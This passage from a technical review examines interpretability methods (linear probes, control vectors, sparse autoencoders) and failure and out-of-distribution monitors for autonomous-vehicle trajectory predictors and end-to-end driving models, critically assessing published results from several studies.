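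The thesis contains a better test of faithfulness, although its purpose was to see how well the network tolerated a faulty rule. Baden took two trained networks, which used an older interaction rule than TPK's, and replaced their importance scores with random numbers. In the network that mixed scores and attention as TPK does, the minADE went from 0.83 to 0.82 metres. In the other, which multiplied them and so could not bypass the rule, the minADE went from 0.85 to 0.86 metres. Giving all the importance to one randomly chosen neighbour raised it only to 0.88 metres.

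If the scores explained the forecasts, scrambling them should have reduced accuracy more than it did. Baden acknowledges that the interaction layer has limited influence, perhaps because many targets drive straight on or because the network passes little of the layer's output forward. The evidence is incomplete because the average can stay stable while forecasts for individual scenes change, as the CausalAgents results show. Measuring how far each predicted path moved after scrambling would settle the question.

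### What the rules cost in accuracy

After equal training, HPTR had a minADE of 0.82 metres both with and without the interaction rule. Adding the movement limits and separate layers for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists raised the error to 0.97 metres. Twice as much training reduced it to 0.90 metres, still 10% above the version without these additions. The original HPTR reached 0.69 metres, but it had trained for longer and with a different objective.

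Part of this error comes from noise in the recordings. Even a program that was given the true paths and followed them as closely as the limits allowed had an average error of 0.21 metres, because some recorded movements were impossible. A predictor without limits can lower its error by reproducing this noise, but that would not help a planner.

The turning limit can make forecasts more credible for most road users but worse for cyclists, a vulnerable minority. Cyclists lost the most accuracy, with their minADE rising from 1.07 to 1.42 metres in the comparison with equal training. Baden suggests that the limit may be too strict for them. Only 2% of the dataset's targets are cyclists, so the overall average barely reflects this loss.

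Motzkus and colleagues point out that no set of correct explanations exists for grading methods like these. Simulations such as those of Rahimi and colleagues can show which pedestrian influenced another, but a faithful explanation has to show what influenced the network, even where the network models the traffic incorrectly.

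## Reading and altering a predictor's hidden states

Deletion tests and Shapley values compare a predictor's forecasts as its input changes, without examining its hidden states. Some researchers have instead tried to work out what the numbers in those states mean in human terms, then altered them to see whether the forecast changed as expected.

### Linear probes

A single number in a hidden state rarely represents something as simple as speed, but a combination of many numbers may. Researchers can test for this with a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. They train the probe on scenes where they know the right answer and leave the predictor unchanged. The probe does very little computation, so if it is accurate, the hidden state already contained the information in a form that a weighted sum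 can extract.

In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) attached probes to three transformer predictors (Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR) to classify agents by speed, acceleration, direction and type. The speed probes used four classes: backwards, low (below 25 km/h), moderate, and high (above 50 km/h). With RedMotion, the speed probe had an accuracy of 0.945 on the Waymo data and 0.753 on Argoverse 2.

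The baseline for both figures is a probe that always predicts the low-speed class, which would be right for about 62% of the Waymo examples and 53% of those in Argoverse 2. The predictors also receive each agent's past speed as an input, so the probe shows that the network retained this information, which is less surprising than if the network had inferred it.

### Control vectors

If slow and fast agents produce different hidden states, the direction from one group to the other may amount to "faster". Taş and Wagner computed such directions, called control vectors, from opposites: low and high speed, braking and accelerating, left and right turns, pedestrians and vehicles. For speed, they took the differences between the hidden states of fast and slow agents. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, to find the one direction that best accounts for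 those differences. While the trained network was making forecasts, they added the vector to its hidden states:

h′ = h + τv

The new hidden state is h + τv, where h is the original hidden state, v is the control vector, and τ sets the strength and sign of the change. RedMotion's hidden states have 128 numbers, but this example uses two. If h is (2, 1), v is (0.8, 0.6) and τ is 10, the new hidden state is (10, 7). The rest of the network then computes its forecast from the new hidden state as usual.

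The differences between fast and slow agents can contain more than speed, because networks often use the same numbers for several features at once. Taş and Wagner used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate them. An SAE has an encoder, which rewrites the hidden state as a list of feature activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds the hidden state from that list. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding but penalises activation, so most features stay at or near zero in any one scene. Ideally, each feature then stands for one thing. The control vector now comes from the features:

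s = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

v′ = PCA(s_fast − s_slow)

v = W_dec v′ + b_dec

The SAE learns the weights W and constants b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The last line turns the result back into 128 numbers. The SAE does not have to run in the vehicle, and adding the finished vector took about a millisecond.

On the Waymo data, the predicted speed changed almost in proportion to τ. For speed changes of up to 50% in either direction, the correlation was 0.993, and a τ of −50 cut the speed by roughly 50%. The SAE contributed little to this correlation, since PCA alone reached 0.988.

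The vectors are less precise than their names imply. The speed vector is 9.5 degrees from the acceleration vector and 7.8 degrees from the vector that leads from pedestrians to vehicles. Taş and Wagner consider this natural because vehicles move faster than people, but it means that adding the speed vector to a pedestrian's hidden state also makes that state more like a vehicle's.

They added the vectors at an early stage of the network. In the RedMotion version they used, this stage processes only the agent's own past movement, before it is combined with lanes or neighbours. Pushing the hidden state towards "fast" is therefore similar to feeding in a faster past. In one example that fits this reading, they applied a strong push to the right to a car that was turning left. The forecast had the car standing still, probably because the push cancelled the turn and left what looked like a stationary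 past. In another example, a push towards higher speed also changed the car's predicted route so that it still followed the lanes. The later layers, which combine movement with the map, were working normally on the altered information.

### Correcting forecasts for slower traffic

Taş and Wagner then used the speed vector to correct a predictor for traffic that moves more slowly than the traffic in its training data. They created this slower traffic by stretching the first half of each recorded future path in the Waymo validation data over the path's full duration, which roughly halved the speed.

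| Correction | minADE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.271 m | 0.580 |
| τ = −30 | 1.685 m | 0.224 |
| τ = −50 | 1.174 m | 0.236 |
| τ = −70 | 1.808 m | 0.302 |

The best setting cut the error by 64% without retraining. But the researchers knew the size of the shift because they had made it, and a τ that was off by 20 added at least half a metre of error. The test also changed only the future motion. Drivers in a slower city would normally have driven slowly during the observed past too, and the predictor could have used that. A much simpler correction for this artificial shift would be to stretch the predicted paths in the same way as the recorded ones, but the comparison does not include it.

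The method worked much less well on Argoverse 2. The speed vector reduced speeds by at most 3%, and the correlation between τ and speed fell to 0.877. Taş and Wagner had to compute the vector from low and moderate speeds because low and high speeds gave poor results. Even on the Waymo data, using 25 to 50 km/h as the slow class instead of speeds below 25 km/h reduced the correlation from 0.993 to 0.355. They conclude that control vectors need well-separated hidden states. The lower probe accuracy on Argoverse 2 fits this conclusion, but two datasets are not much evidence for a general rule.

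### The features in Wayformer

Taş and Wagner decided in advance which features to look for. Motzkus and colleagues let an SAE find them. They applied it to their small version of Wayformer, at the point where the encoder has combined the road, the agents and the traffic lights into one description of the scene. Their SAE works in three steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc x)

z = TopK(z)

x̂ = W_dec z

The description x has 12,288 numbers, and z has four times as many features, 49,152. TopK keeps the 128 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then produces x̂, a reconstruction of x, and Wayformer makes its forecast from that. During training, the SAE minimises

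L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sum of the activations, with λ setting how much it counts.

The reconstruction is imperfect, so the forecasts change even if nobody changes a feature. On average, the closest path from the altered model lay 26 centimetres from the path that the original model had rated most probable. Motzkus and colleagues consider this low compared with Wayformer's ordinary error of 135 centimetres. However, their measure, minADE, does not account for probabilities, so it would not reflect a change from a 70% to a 30% chance of waiting.

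To find out what a feature stands for, Motzkus and colleagues looked at the scenes that activated it most. Every scene shown for feature 6958 was a left turn. Feature 7828 seemed to respond to slight right turns along a lane, and feature 21952 perhaps to dense traffic with pedestrians on the pavement. Some features had no identifiable property. Feature 23899 responded to a single scene, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting. It is unclear whether Wayformer or the SAE had memorised the scene, and it would be a fault in the predictor only if Wayformer had.

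People have to do this labelling by hand, because no ready-made model can describe such traffic diagrams the way image models describe photographs. Of the 49,152 features, 26,999 became active. Inspecting these for one minute each would take 450 hours. Motzkus and colleagues suggest grouping features that tend to be active together and examining the groups first.

The researchers tested the label "left turn" by increasing the activation of feature 6958 in randomly chosen scenes. The forecasts shifted strongly towards left turns whatever the scene, and much further than when the researchers changed other features. This shows that a strong enough activation can override the rest of the scene. It does not show how much the feature contributes when Wayformer correctly forecasts an ordinary left turn, since several other features are active in left turns too. The researchers see a security risk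 because an attacker who found an input that activates the feature could trigger false forecasts, but they did not construct such an input.

### Clusters that match the route

For the third experiment, described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built an end-to-end driving model. Its inputs are one front-camera image, the car's movement over the last four seconds and an instruction to go straight, left or right. The model generates 50 possible paths for the next five seconds and picks the one with the lowest estimated error. They applied an SAE with 384 features, 24 of them active at a time, to the hidden state just before the model generates the paths.

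Gagvani and colleagues linked features that tended to be active in the same scenes, which produced four clusters. They assigned each of 106,360 validation scenes to its most active cluster and named each cluster after the most common route instruction among its scenes. Two clusters were named for driving straight, one for left turns and one for right turns. A scene's cluster name matched its route instruction 98.3% of the time.

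The clusters identified 99.8% of the straight scenes, but only 92.9% of the left turns and 86.4% of the right turns. For the overall accuracy to be 98.3%, between 78% and 89% of the scenes must have been straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right at least 78% of the time. The clusters also depend somewhat on a threshold. A looser threshold merged 238 features into a single cluster, while a stricter one kept the four main clusters and added two tiny ones.

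The larger problem is that the route instruction was an input. The model combines it with the car's past movement to form the initial hidden state, which four network blocks then update with information from the image. The clusters show that the instruction was still present after these updates and that the SAE sorted features by it without labels, but not that the model understands junctions. The two "straight" clusters differ in the car's speed, which was also an input. A cluster for red lights or pedestrians would have been more informative, because that information could only have come from the image.

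Gagvani and colleagues anticipated this objection and measured how much the image matters. They ran 9,000 images through the model, each with all three instructions and with two motion histories, one stationary and one moving at about 6 m/s. They calculated how much of the variation in the SAE features each input accounted for.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route instruction | 26.1% |
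| Past movement | 24.0% |
| Instruction and past movement together | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image together with one or both other inputs | 18.5% |

About a third of the variation in the features thus depends on the image, and the other two thirds would occur without it. The exact shares depend on the test's design, which gave each image all three instructions equally often, including some that did not suit the road. The shares also don't measure how much the variation affects the driving, since a red light might change only a few features and still stop the car.

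### Edited images

The researchers edited the camera images and kept the other inputs fixed to connect features with things in the street. One AI model proposed a change that suited the scene, and another made the edit. From 1,000 scenes they obtained 615 edited images, including 193 in which a green light became red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. In one example, a red light changed the planned path from driving on to stopping fully, and a few features changed sharply.

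Not every edit worked. In one image, the editing model distorted the scene and deleted parked cars while adding a stop sign, so the change in features cannot be attributed to the sign alone. In another, a clearly visible new stop sign barely shortened the planned path, which may reveal a weakness in the driving model. An engineer could find that weakness by comparing the planned paths before and after the edit, without looking at any features.

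Gagvani and colleagues then raised features one at a time and measured the effect on braking. If a feature represents a reason to stop, it should rise when a red light appears, and raising it by hand should make the car brake. The direction of a feature's response to the red light agreed with the direction of its effect on braking in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between the size of a feature's response and its effect on braking was 0.172, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. The researchers call the agreement positive but moderate. It is too weak for an engineer to predict a feature's effect on braking from its response to a red light.

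The last test used the features to improve the model's choice among its 50 paths. A small added network read the SAE features and corrected the estimated errors, which reduced the average displacement error of the chosen path by 3.44%. The reduction was 2.74% when the same network read the original hidden state, and 2.86% when it used an encoder that started from random weights and learned the task directly. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from adding a second network and did not depend on the SAE features. With an average error of 1.40 metres, the whole gain is about five centimetres, of which the SAE contributed about one centimetre. The results give no range over repeated training runs, so a difference of one centimetre could be due to chance.

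### Information present, information used

A probe can accurately read information such as speed from a hidden state even if the later layers never use it. Steering the hidden state shows that the later layers do use the information, because the forecast changes, but it may put the network into a state that no real scene would produce.

Suppose a probe can detect from the hidden state that a pedestrian at the kerb is leaning forward, and pushing the hidden state strongly in the "leaning" direction makes the predictor forecast a crossing. Even so, leaning might change the hidden state so little in ordinary scenes that the forecast depends almost entirely on the pedestrian's distance from the kerb. To find out, an engineer would have to remove the information about leaning from the hidden state in scenes where people do lean, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the forecast changes.

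In the end-to-end driver, a feature's association with a behavior often failed to predict the effect of altering the feature. For each feature, Gagvani and colleagues compared the behavior that usually accompanied it in unedited scenes with the effect of raising its value. The two had the same direction in 57% of features for braking but only 40% for the sharpness of turns, so raising a feature that normally accompanied sharper turns more often made the path straighter. The researchers attribute this partly to the sensitivity of the curvature measure.

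Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, tested conditions closer to normal use. They studied GTRS, an end-to-end model that gives each candidate path separate scores for collisions, traffic lights, progress and other criteria. Using real scenes, they replaced one SAE feature at a time with its average value and measured how each score changed. Features that respond to a car ahead affected the collision scores, as they should, but one of them also affected the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a learned correlation, since a car close in front often means a junction or a red light.

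This suggests that the model might misjudge a red light when no car is waiting at it. That could be tested, but the paper reports no such test. The model's score for obeying traffic lights on the paper's benchmark was already 0.999 out of 1, so the correlation did little measurable harm there.

Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features that seemed to lower several scores. The overall driving score, an extended version of NAVSIM's, rose from 0.496 to 0.593. Collisions and departures from the drivable area became rarer, but the progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the model drove more cautiously. The overall score had been 0.524 before the SAE was inserted, so the net gain over the original model was 0.069. A larger SAE of the same type raised the score to 0.552 with no features switched off, so part of such a gain can come from the SAE's reconstruction errors rather than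 from understanding the features.

### Predicting failures in advance

None of the three main experiments predicted a failure before it happened. Motzkus and Bernhard corrected faults that were already lowering a benchmark score. Other researchers have predicted failures from hidden states, but their monitors output a risk score without explaining it.

In an early example, *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on the errors of past forecasts to estimate how wrong a new forecast will be from the hidden states of the predictor, HiVT. To test the network, they discarded forecasts in order of estimated error, highest first, and tracked the average error of the rest. On the resulting score, where lower is better, random discarding got 0.536 and a perfect ranking 0.190. The network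 got 0.232, which is 88% of the possible improvement. Ranking forecasts by the spread that HiVT outputs with them got 0.244, almost as good, and needs no access to hidden states.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used a monitor's warnings to brake the car. The monitor reads the hidden states in which an end-to-end planner represents its own plan and the movements of other road users, and estimates whether the plan will lead to a collision. In simulated scenes designed to provoke crashes, the planner UniAD collided in 63.9% of runs. Braking to a standstill at each warning reduced the rate to 26.5%, or to 23.7% when the monitor also received the distances between the planned path and the predicted paths of other road users.

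The warnings predicted failure early enough to prevent many of the crashes. But the scenes were far more dangerous than ordinary traffic, and about half of the samples led to a collision. At a setting that caught half of all collisions, 95% of the warnings were correct. On recordings of ordinary driving with four planners, only 47% to 63% of warnings were correct at the same catch rate. The false warnings would have caused needless braking, a problem that contributed to the rear-end crashes that led to one of Zoox's recalls.

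Research on robot arms has begun to link failure warnings to their causes. The monitor in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) predicts the type of failure as well as the risk. If it predicts a failed grasp, the robot pauses, shifts its gripper sideways and resumes. If it predicts that the robot will put an object in the wrong place, the gripper moves slightly towards the destination instead. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies an SAE to 500 robot runs to look for individual features that accompany success or failure, which the driving studies have not done.

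A monitor may not need hidden states at all. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared monitors for VAD, another end-to-end planner. One read VAD's hidden state, and another read only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path, all of which are available outside the network. The scores below give the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

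| Failure to predict | Hidden state | Motion, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path more than 2 m from the human driver's, on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not given |

The outside information did better than the hidden state's 0.868, and adding the hidden state to it brought no measurable improvement, so that score alone is not a good reason to monitor hidden states. The first row favours the outside information because the planned path is part of the definition of the failure. The second row shows the same result without that advantage, since the monitor had no map.

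Comparing the hidden state only with a weak monitor can make it seem necessary. On a combined measure of large errors and collisions, the hidden state scored 0.844. A monitor using the planned path and command scored 0.815, and one using the car's motion and command scored 0.753, so a researcher who tested only against either of these would have concluded that the hidden state was needed. A monitor using the planned path, the car's motion and the command together scored 0.900.

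In sharp turns, even the best monitors that Advani and colleagues tested were close to chance at recognising when the planned path headed in the wrong direction. Their monitors were fairly simple, and a more complex one might extract something from the hidden states that theirs missed. They also tested only two models, VAD and one that draws lane maps, and used recorded driving.

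## Alarms triggered by prediction error

The monitors described so far estimate the risk of a failure in advance. A vehicle can also compare each forecast with what later happened. Even a good predictor is sometimes wrong, but a lasting rise in errors suggests that conditions have changed. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) treats detecting this shift as a change-point problem. The errors start to follow a different distribution at some unknown moment, and the aim is to raise an alarm soon afterwards while keeping false alarms rare.

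### Adding up the evidence

Their method uses CUSUM (cumulative sum), a rule from industrial quality control that dates from 1954:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ln[g(e_t) / f(e_t)])

Here e_t is the prediction error at step t, f is the distribution of errors in familiar conditions, and g is their distribution in unfamiliar ones. The logarithm is positive if the error is more likely under g and negative if it is more likely under f. The alarm goes off when S_t reaches a threshold b. Because S_t cannot fall below zero, a long run of good forecasts does not delay a later alarm.

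Suppose errors average 1 metre in familiar conditions and 2 metres in unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in both. Then f = N(1, 0.5²), g = N(2, 0.5²), and the logarithm simplifies to 4e_t − 6, so any error above 1.5 metres raises the sum. With b = 5:

| Step | Error | Added to the sum | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | −2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 m | −1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.9 m | +1.6 | 1.6 |
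| 4 | 2.1 m | +2.4 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.8 m | +1.2 | 5.2 |

The alarm triggers at the fifth step. None of these errors would have triggered it alone, because a single error would have to reach 2.75 metres to do so.

Raising the threshold b makes false alarms less frequent but delays the detection of real changes. In theory, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b steps, and the detection delay is roughly b divided by the average amount that each error adds after the change, which is 2 in this example. With b = 5, the lower bound on the average time to a false alarm is only 148 steps, or 74 seconds at two steps per second. Raising b to 11.2 extends that bound to about ten hours and increases the delay only from about 2.5 steps to 5.6.

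The guarantee on false alarms assumes that successive errors are independent, which they usually aren't. Two forecasts made half a second apart cover almost the same future period, so if one is wrong, the next probably is too. One misjudged pedestrian can cause several large errors in a row, making false alarms more frequent than the guarantee implies.

Engineers can estimate f from recorded driving, but they rarely know g in advance. Guo and colleagues therefore also test a version that replaces g with a copy of f shifted upwards by a chosen amount. When the errors had risen by 2.5, an assumed shift of 1 worked, but assumed shifts of 5 and 10 did not. If f is a single bell curve, an error counts as evidence of a change only if it exceeds the usual average by more than half the assumed shift. With an assumed shift of 10, that threshold is 5, so most errors that have risen by 2.5 count as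 evidence that nothing has changed. It is therefore safer for engineers to set the assumed shift to the smallest rise worth detecting.

### Separate sums for easy and difficult traffic

A single distribution f describes prediction errors in ordinary driving poorly. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that errors fall into two overlapping groups, one low and one high. The high group made up between 5.9% and 42.3% of the total, depending on the predictor and the dataset. On a trip from a busy city centre to an airport, a car would start with many high errors and have mostly low ones by the time it was on the motorway. A single threshold for the whole trip would either raise false alarms in the city or react late on the motorway.

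The mode-aware CUSUM keeps a separate sum and threshold for each condition. ("Mode" here means a level of error, not one of the predicted futures.) At each step, it assigns the latest error to whichever condition makes that error more likely, accounting for how common each condition is. It then updates only that condition's sum, using that condition's f. Each threshold depends on the spread of the last 50 errors in its condition and on the chosen rates of false and missed alarms.

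If errors at busy junctions normally average 2 metres, the simple rule in the worked example would raise an alarm within about three steps of reaching such a junction. The mode-aware version would assign these errors to the high-error condition, where they are normal, and raise no alarm.

The same step can hide a real rise in error, because it assigns each error to a condition by size alone. If snow on an easy road raises errors from 1 to 2 metres, the step assigns them to the high-error condition, where they look normal. Information about the road could distinguish these errors from those on a hard road, but Guo and Su found that the number of road users and their speeds barely changed when the error level switched, so they use only the errors.

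### Scores and false alarms

Guo and Su tested the method on three datasets: nuScenes; ApolloScape, which covers dense city traffic in China; and NGSIM, which covers traffic on two US highways. Two neural networks, GRIP++ and FQA, made the forecasts. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that an unfamiliar sample scores higher than a familiar one. Mode-aware CUSUM reached 0.93 with GRIP++ and 0.95 with FQA, compared with 0.87 and 0.89 for plain CUSUM. It took 5.1 milliseconds per step, compared with 4.3 for plain CUSUM and 38.7 for an ensemble of networks.

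These scores assume that engineers know g exactly, so Guo and Su describe them as an upper bound on performance. The delay was 8.2 steps in that case and 9.1 steps when only the mean and variance of g were known. With an assumed shift, which is the setting closest to real driving, the delay rose to 12.4 steps and the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.895.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms if unfamiliar conditions are rare. Averaged over all catch rates, only about 11% of the samples flagged with GRIP++ and 20% of those flagged with FQA were unfamiliar. With plain CUSUM, the shares were 5% and 8%.

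It is less clear how often a driver would experience a false alarm. In simulated error sequences where the two conditions alternated realistically, the average time to a false alarm was about 2,200 steps, or 19 minutes at two steps per second. Elsewhere the paper reports a false-alarm rate of 0.034. By the paper's own definition, this means one false alarm every 29 steps, or about every 15 seconds, but the figure may instead be a share of test sequences.

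### The wait before an error is known

The average error of a three-second forecast can be computed only after the three seconds have passed. The reported delays exclude this wait because they are measured from the first forecast made after the change to the forecast whose error triggers the alarm.

The table converts the delays into seconds and adds the horizon. The frame rates and horizons come from *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022). *GRIP++* (2019), which introduced the predictor, gives the same frame rates for ApolloScape and NGSIM. Guo and Su don't report delays separately for each dataset, so the table applies the same range to all three.

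| Dataset | Steps per second | Delay of 8.2 to 12.4 steps | Horizon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApolloScape | 2 | 4.1 to 6.2 s | 3 s | 7.1 to 9.2 s |
| nuScenes | 2 | 4.1 to 6.2 s | 6 s | 10.1 to 12.2 s |
| NGSIM | 5 | 1.6 to 2.5 s | 5 s | 6.6 to 7.5 s |

At 10 m/s, a car covers 71 metres in 7.1 seconds. In Tempe, only 5.6 seconds passed between the first detection of Elaine Herzberg and the impact, which is shorter than any total in the table. The 5.1 milliseconds of computing time is negligible by comparison. An alarm of this kind comes too late for the first dangerous encounter, but it suits lasting conditions such as snow, an unfamiliar city or a misaligned sensor.

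Engineers could detect errors sooner by scoring only the beginning of each forecast. Herzberg walked about 0.9 metres every half second, so a "static" forecast for her was off by about that much after half a second. But early errors are usually smaller than later ones and harder to distinguish from sensor noise, and a forecast can be accurate for the first second yet miss the turn that follows.

### Unfamiliar conditions made to order

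To measure an alarm's delay, researchers need to know exactly when conditions changed. In the CUSUM studies, they therefore created the change themselves, using a method that Zhang and colleagues had designed to attack predictors. The method repeatedly adjusts a vehicle's recorded past path in whatever direction most increases the prediction error. No point may move by more than a metre, and speed, acceleration and changes in acceleration must stay within three standard deviations of their averages. In the original study, such adjustments raised prediction errors by about 150%.

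Guo and colleagues call the resulting scenes "deceptive" because a person would hardly notice anything odd, and treat them as a stand-in for real disturbances such as debris on the road. But the test favours CUSUM because the program chose each adjustment for its effect on the error, which CUSUM tracks. The test leaves out unfamiliar conditions that do not change the error.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the altered paths change acceleration unusually often, and proposed a simpler check that flags any path whose acceleration varies too much. This check needs only past movement, so it doesn't have to wait for the outcome, but none of the CUSUM studies includes it in its comparisons.

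Real changes in conditions can increase the error by much less than the doubling in the worked example. Wiederer and colleagues trained a predictor on drives in Moscow without rain or snow, then tested it on drives in bad weather and in other cities, including Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv. The average error, weighted by the probability of each predicted path, rose from 1.03 to 1.23 metres. If the error in the worked example rose by 20%, each step would add an average of 0.08 to the sum instead of 2, and an alarm would take about 60 steps instead of two or three, even with g known exactly. A slow alarm matters less when forecasts are only slightly worse on average, but a few of them can still be very bad.

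The predictors are another weakness. Guo and Su say they chose GRIP++ (2019) and FQA (2020) for their different designs, not for being recent. Both output a single path per road user, whereas current predictors return several paths with probabilities, and it isn't obvious which error a monitor should track for those. MinADE ignores the probabilities, and the error of the most probable path can be large even when the forecast is calibrated, as with the pedestrian at the kerb. Tracking the probability that the forecast assigned to the actual path would avoid both problems, but the CUSUM studies don't test this.

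### A successor, and a second set of numbers

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) introduces DC-MMD, a detector that does not require specifying g at all. It divides the errors into blocks of 50 and measures how far each block's distribution is from that of familiar driving. It compares pairs of successive errors, so it can also respond when errors switch between low and high at an unusual rate. These distances feed into a cumulative sum, as in CUSUM.

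DC-MMD had an AUROC of 0.93 on NGSIM, 0.89 on nuScenes and 0.84 on ApolloScape, compared with 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77 for mode-aware CUSUM. Mode-aware CUSUM's delay was about 27 steps, or about 13 seconds at two steps per second. That is more than twice the longest delay in the earlier paper, though different false-alarm settings may explain part of the difference. Other basic figures also vary widely between papers. For GRIP++ on unaltered NGSIM data, the three papers report average displacement errors of 4.35, 7.29 and 0.73 metres. Mode-aware CUSUM beats plain CUSUM in both papers that compare them, so that ranking is more credible than any particular delay.

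DC-MMD's reported delay of 17.5 steps is also hard to reconcile with its design. As written, the algorithm checks for an alarm only at the end of each 50-step block, so it would take at least 50 steps to detect a change at the start of a block. The tests may have used overlapping blocks, as a note on computing requirements suggests.

False alarms remain common. When set to detect 95% of unfamiliar samples, DC-MMD also flags 24% of familiar ones on NGSIM and 39% on ApolloScape. At the same detection rate, mode-aware CUSUM flags 36% and 51%, respectively.

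All these detectors are meant to detect out-of-distribution conditions, but they actually detect a series of wrong forecasts. For example, they raise no alarm in a snowy town if the predictor still performs well there. They also count an error the same way whether or not it affects the car's plan.

### Judging a forecast before the outcome

A monitor that reads the predictor's hidden states can react as soon as a scene appears. The learned error estimate of Wiederer and colleagues, described in the previous section, works this way. They combined it with a second monitor that measures how common similar hidden states were in training. This monitor fits a mixture of six Gaussian distributions to the hidden states of the training scenes and treats a new scene as unfamiliar if its state has a low density under the mixture. Together, the two monitors add 0.14 milliseconds of computing time.

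On the recordings from bad weather and new cities, each monitor did well at one task at most:

| Monitor | Recognising the new conditions (AUROC) | Ranking forecasts by error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature density | 0.568 | 0.440 |
| Learned error estimate | 0.523 | 0.232 |
| Random | 0.500 | 0.536 |
| Perfect | 1.000 | 0.190 |

Feature density detects unfamiliar inputs, while the learned estimate detects forecasts that are likely to be wrong. The results are direct evidence that these are different tasks, since the learned estimate ranked errors almost perfectly but barely distinguished snow from dry weather.

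Even the density monitor was close to chance. One likely reason is that the predictor receives positions, speeds and a map, not camera images, so rain affects its input only if it changes how people move. Many drives in the rain also look much like drives in the dry. Guo and Su report an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 for the same type of monitor on the artificially altered paths. This is consistent with the suspicion that altered paths are easier to detect than real changes, but the comparison is rough. At least in their 2026 paper, they applied the method to the stream of errors rather than to hidden states.

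Shao, Li and Wang (2023), in *Self-Aware Trajectory Prediction for Safe Autonomous Driving*, built a more detailed error estimator for a predictor modelled on GRIP++. The estimator takes the predictor's hidden states and finished forecast as input, and estimates the error separately for each half second of a three-second horizon. A planner could then rely on the first second of a forecast and discount the rest. Shao and colleagues froze the trained predictor before training the estimator, so adding the estimator could not make the forecasts worse.

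Both groups evaluate their estimators by how well they rank forecasts by error. An estimator that estimated every error at half its true size would score the same, but an alarm set at two metres would then miss every error between two and four metres. Neither estimator guarantees a bound on the error, which conformal prediction tries to provide.

### Evidence divided by source

A density score shows that a scene is unfamiliar but not what is unfamiliar about it. Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, addressed this with evidential deep learning, in which the network outputs an amount of evidence for each possible future as well as its probability. Their predictor chooses among 64 candidate paths. The evidence for path c is

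α_c = 1 + N_c r(z | c)

N_c is the number of training examples that followed path c, and r(z | c) measures how common scenes like the current scene z were among those examples. The probability of path c is α_c divided by the total evidence α₀, which is the sum of α_c over all paths.

If there are only two paths, waiting and crossing, a model might assign them evidence of 700 and 300 for a familiar pedestrian, and 3.5 and 1.5 for a child on a sledge. The probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 in both cases, but the total evidence is 1,000 for the pedestrian and 5 for the child. A total of 5 is close to the minimum of 2, which occurs when the training data contained nothing similar. A low total therefore indicates an unfamiliar case, which the Gaussian mixture in the opening section had no term for.

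Itkina and Kochenderfer compute this evidence separately from the agent's past motion, the road layout and the surrounding traffic, then average the results. Each source has its own branch of the network, which ends in a code of four numbers. To keep the sources distinct, they train each branch to reconstruct its part of the input. The past-motion branch does this from its four-number code, but the road layout and the surrounding traffic need more detail, so their branches reconstruct them from 4,096 numbers one layer earlier. When a network trained without roundabouts was tested on them, the evidence from the road layout fell sharply. An engineer could respond by collecting recordings of roundabouts.

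They evaluated the method on nuScenes in two tests. In the first, the training data contained only agents that had moved less than 10 metres in the past second, and faster agents counted as unfamiliar. In the second, the network trained on Singapore drives without roundabouts or big streets, and the unfamiliar scenes came from Boston drives that included a roundabout.

| Method | Faster agents (AUROC) | Boston roundabout drives (AUROC) |
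|---|---|---|
| Evidence from three sources | 0.955 | 0.838 |
| Evidence from one combined source | 0.919 | 0.756 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.913 | 0.553 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.693 | 0.552 |

The first test is easier than it looks because speed defined the unfamiliar group and was also an input. A simple rule that flags any agent above 10 m/s would have scored almost perfectly. In the second test, traffic drives on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston, and this difference may have helped the method as much as the roundabouts did. Some Boston scenes showed ordinary straight roads, which made the test harder.

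Low evidence indicates an unfamiliar input rather than a wrong forecast. The evidence scored only 0.62 on familiar scenes in the speed test and 0.58 in the map test when used to predict whether the chosen path was correct. Adding the evidence also made the predictor slightly less accurate, raising the average error of its most probable path from 4.33 to 4.71 metres in the speed test.

### Scores for unusual traffic

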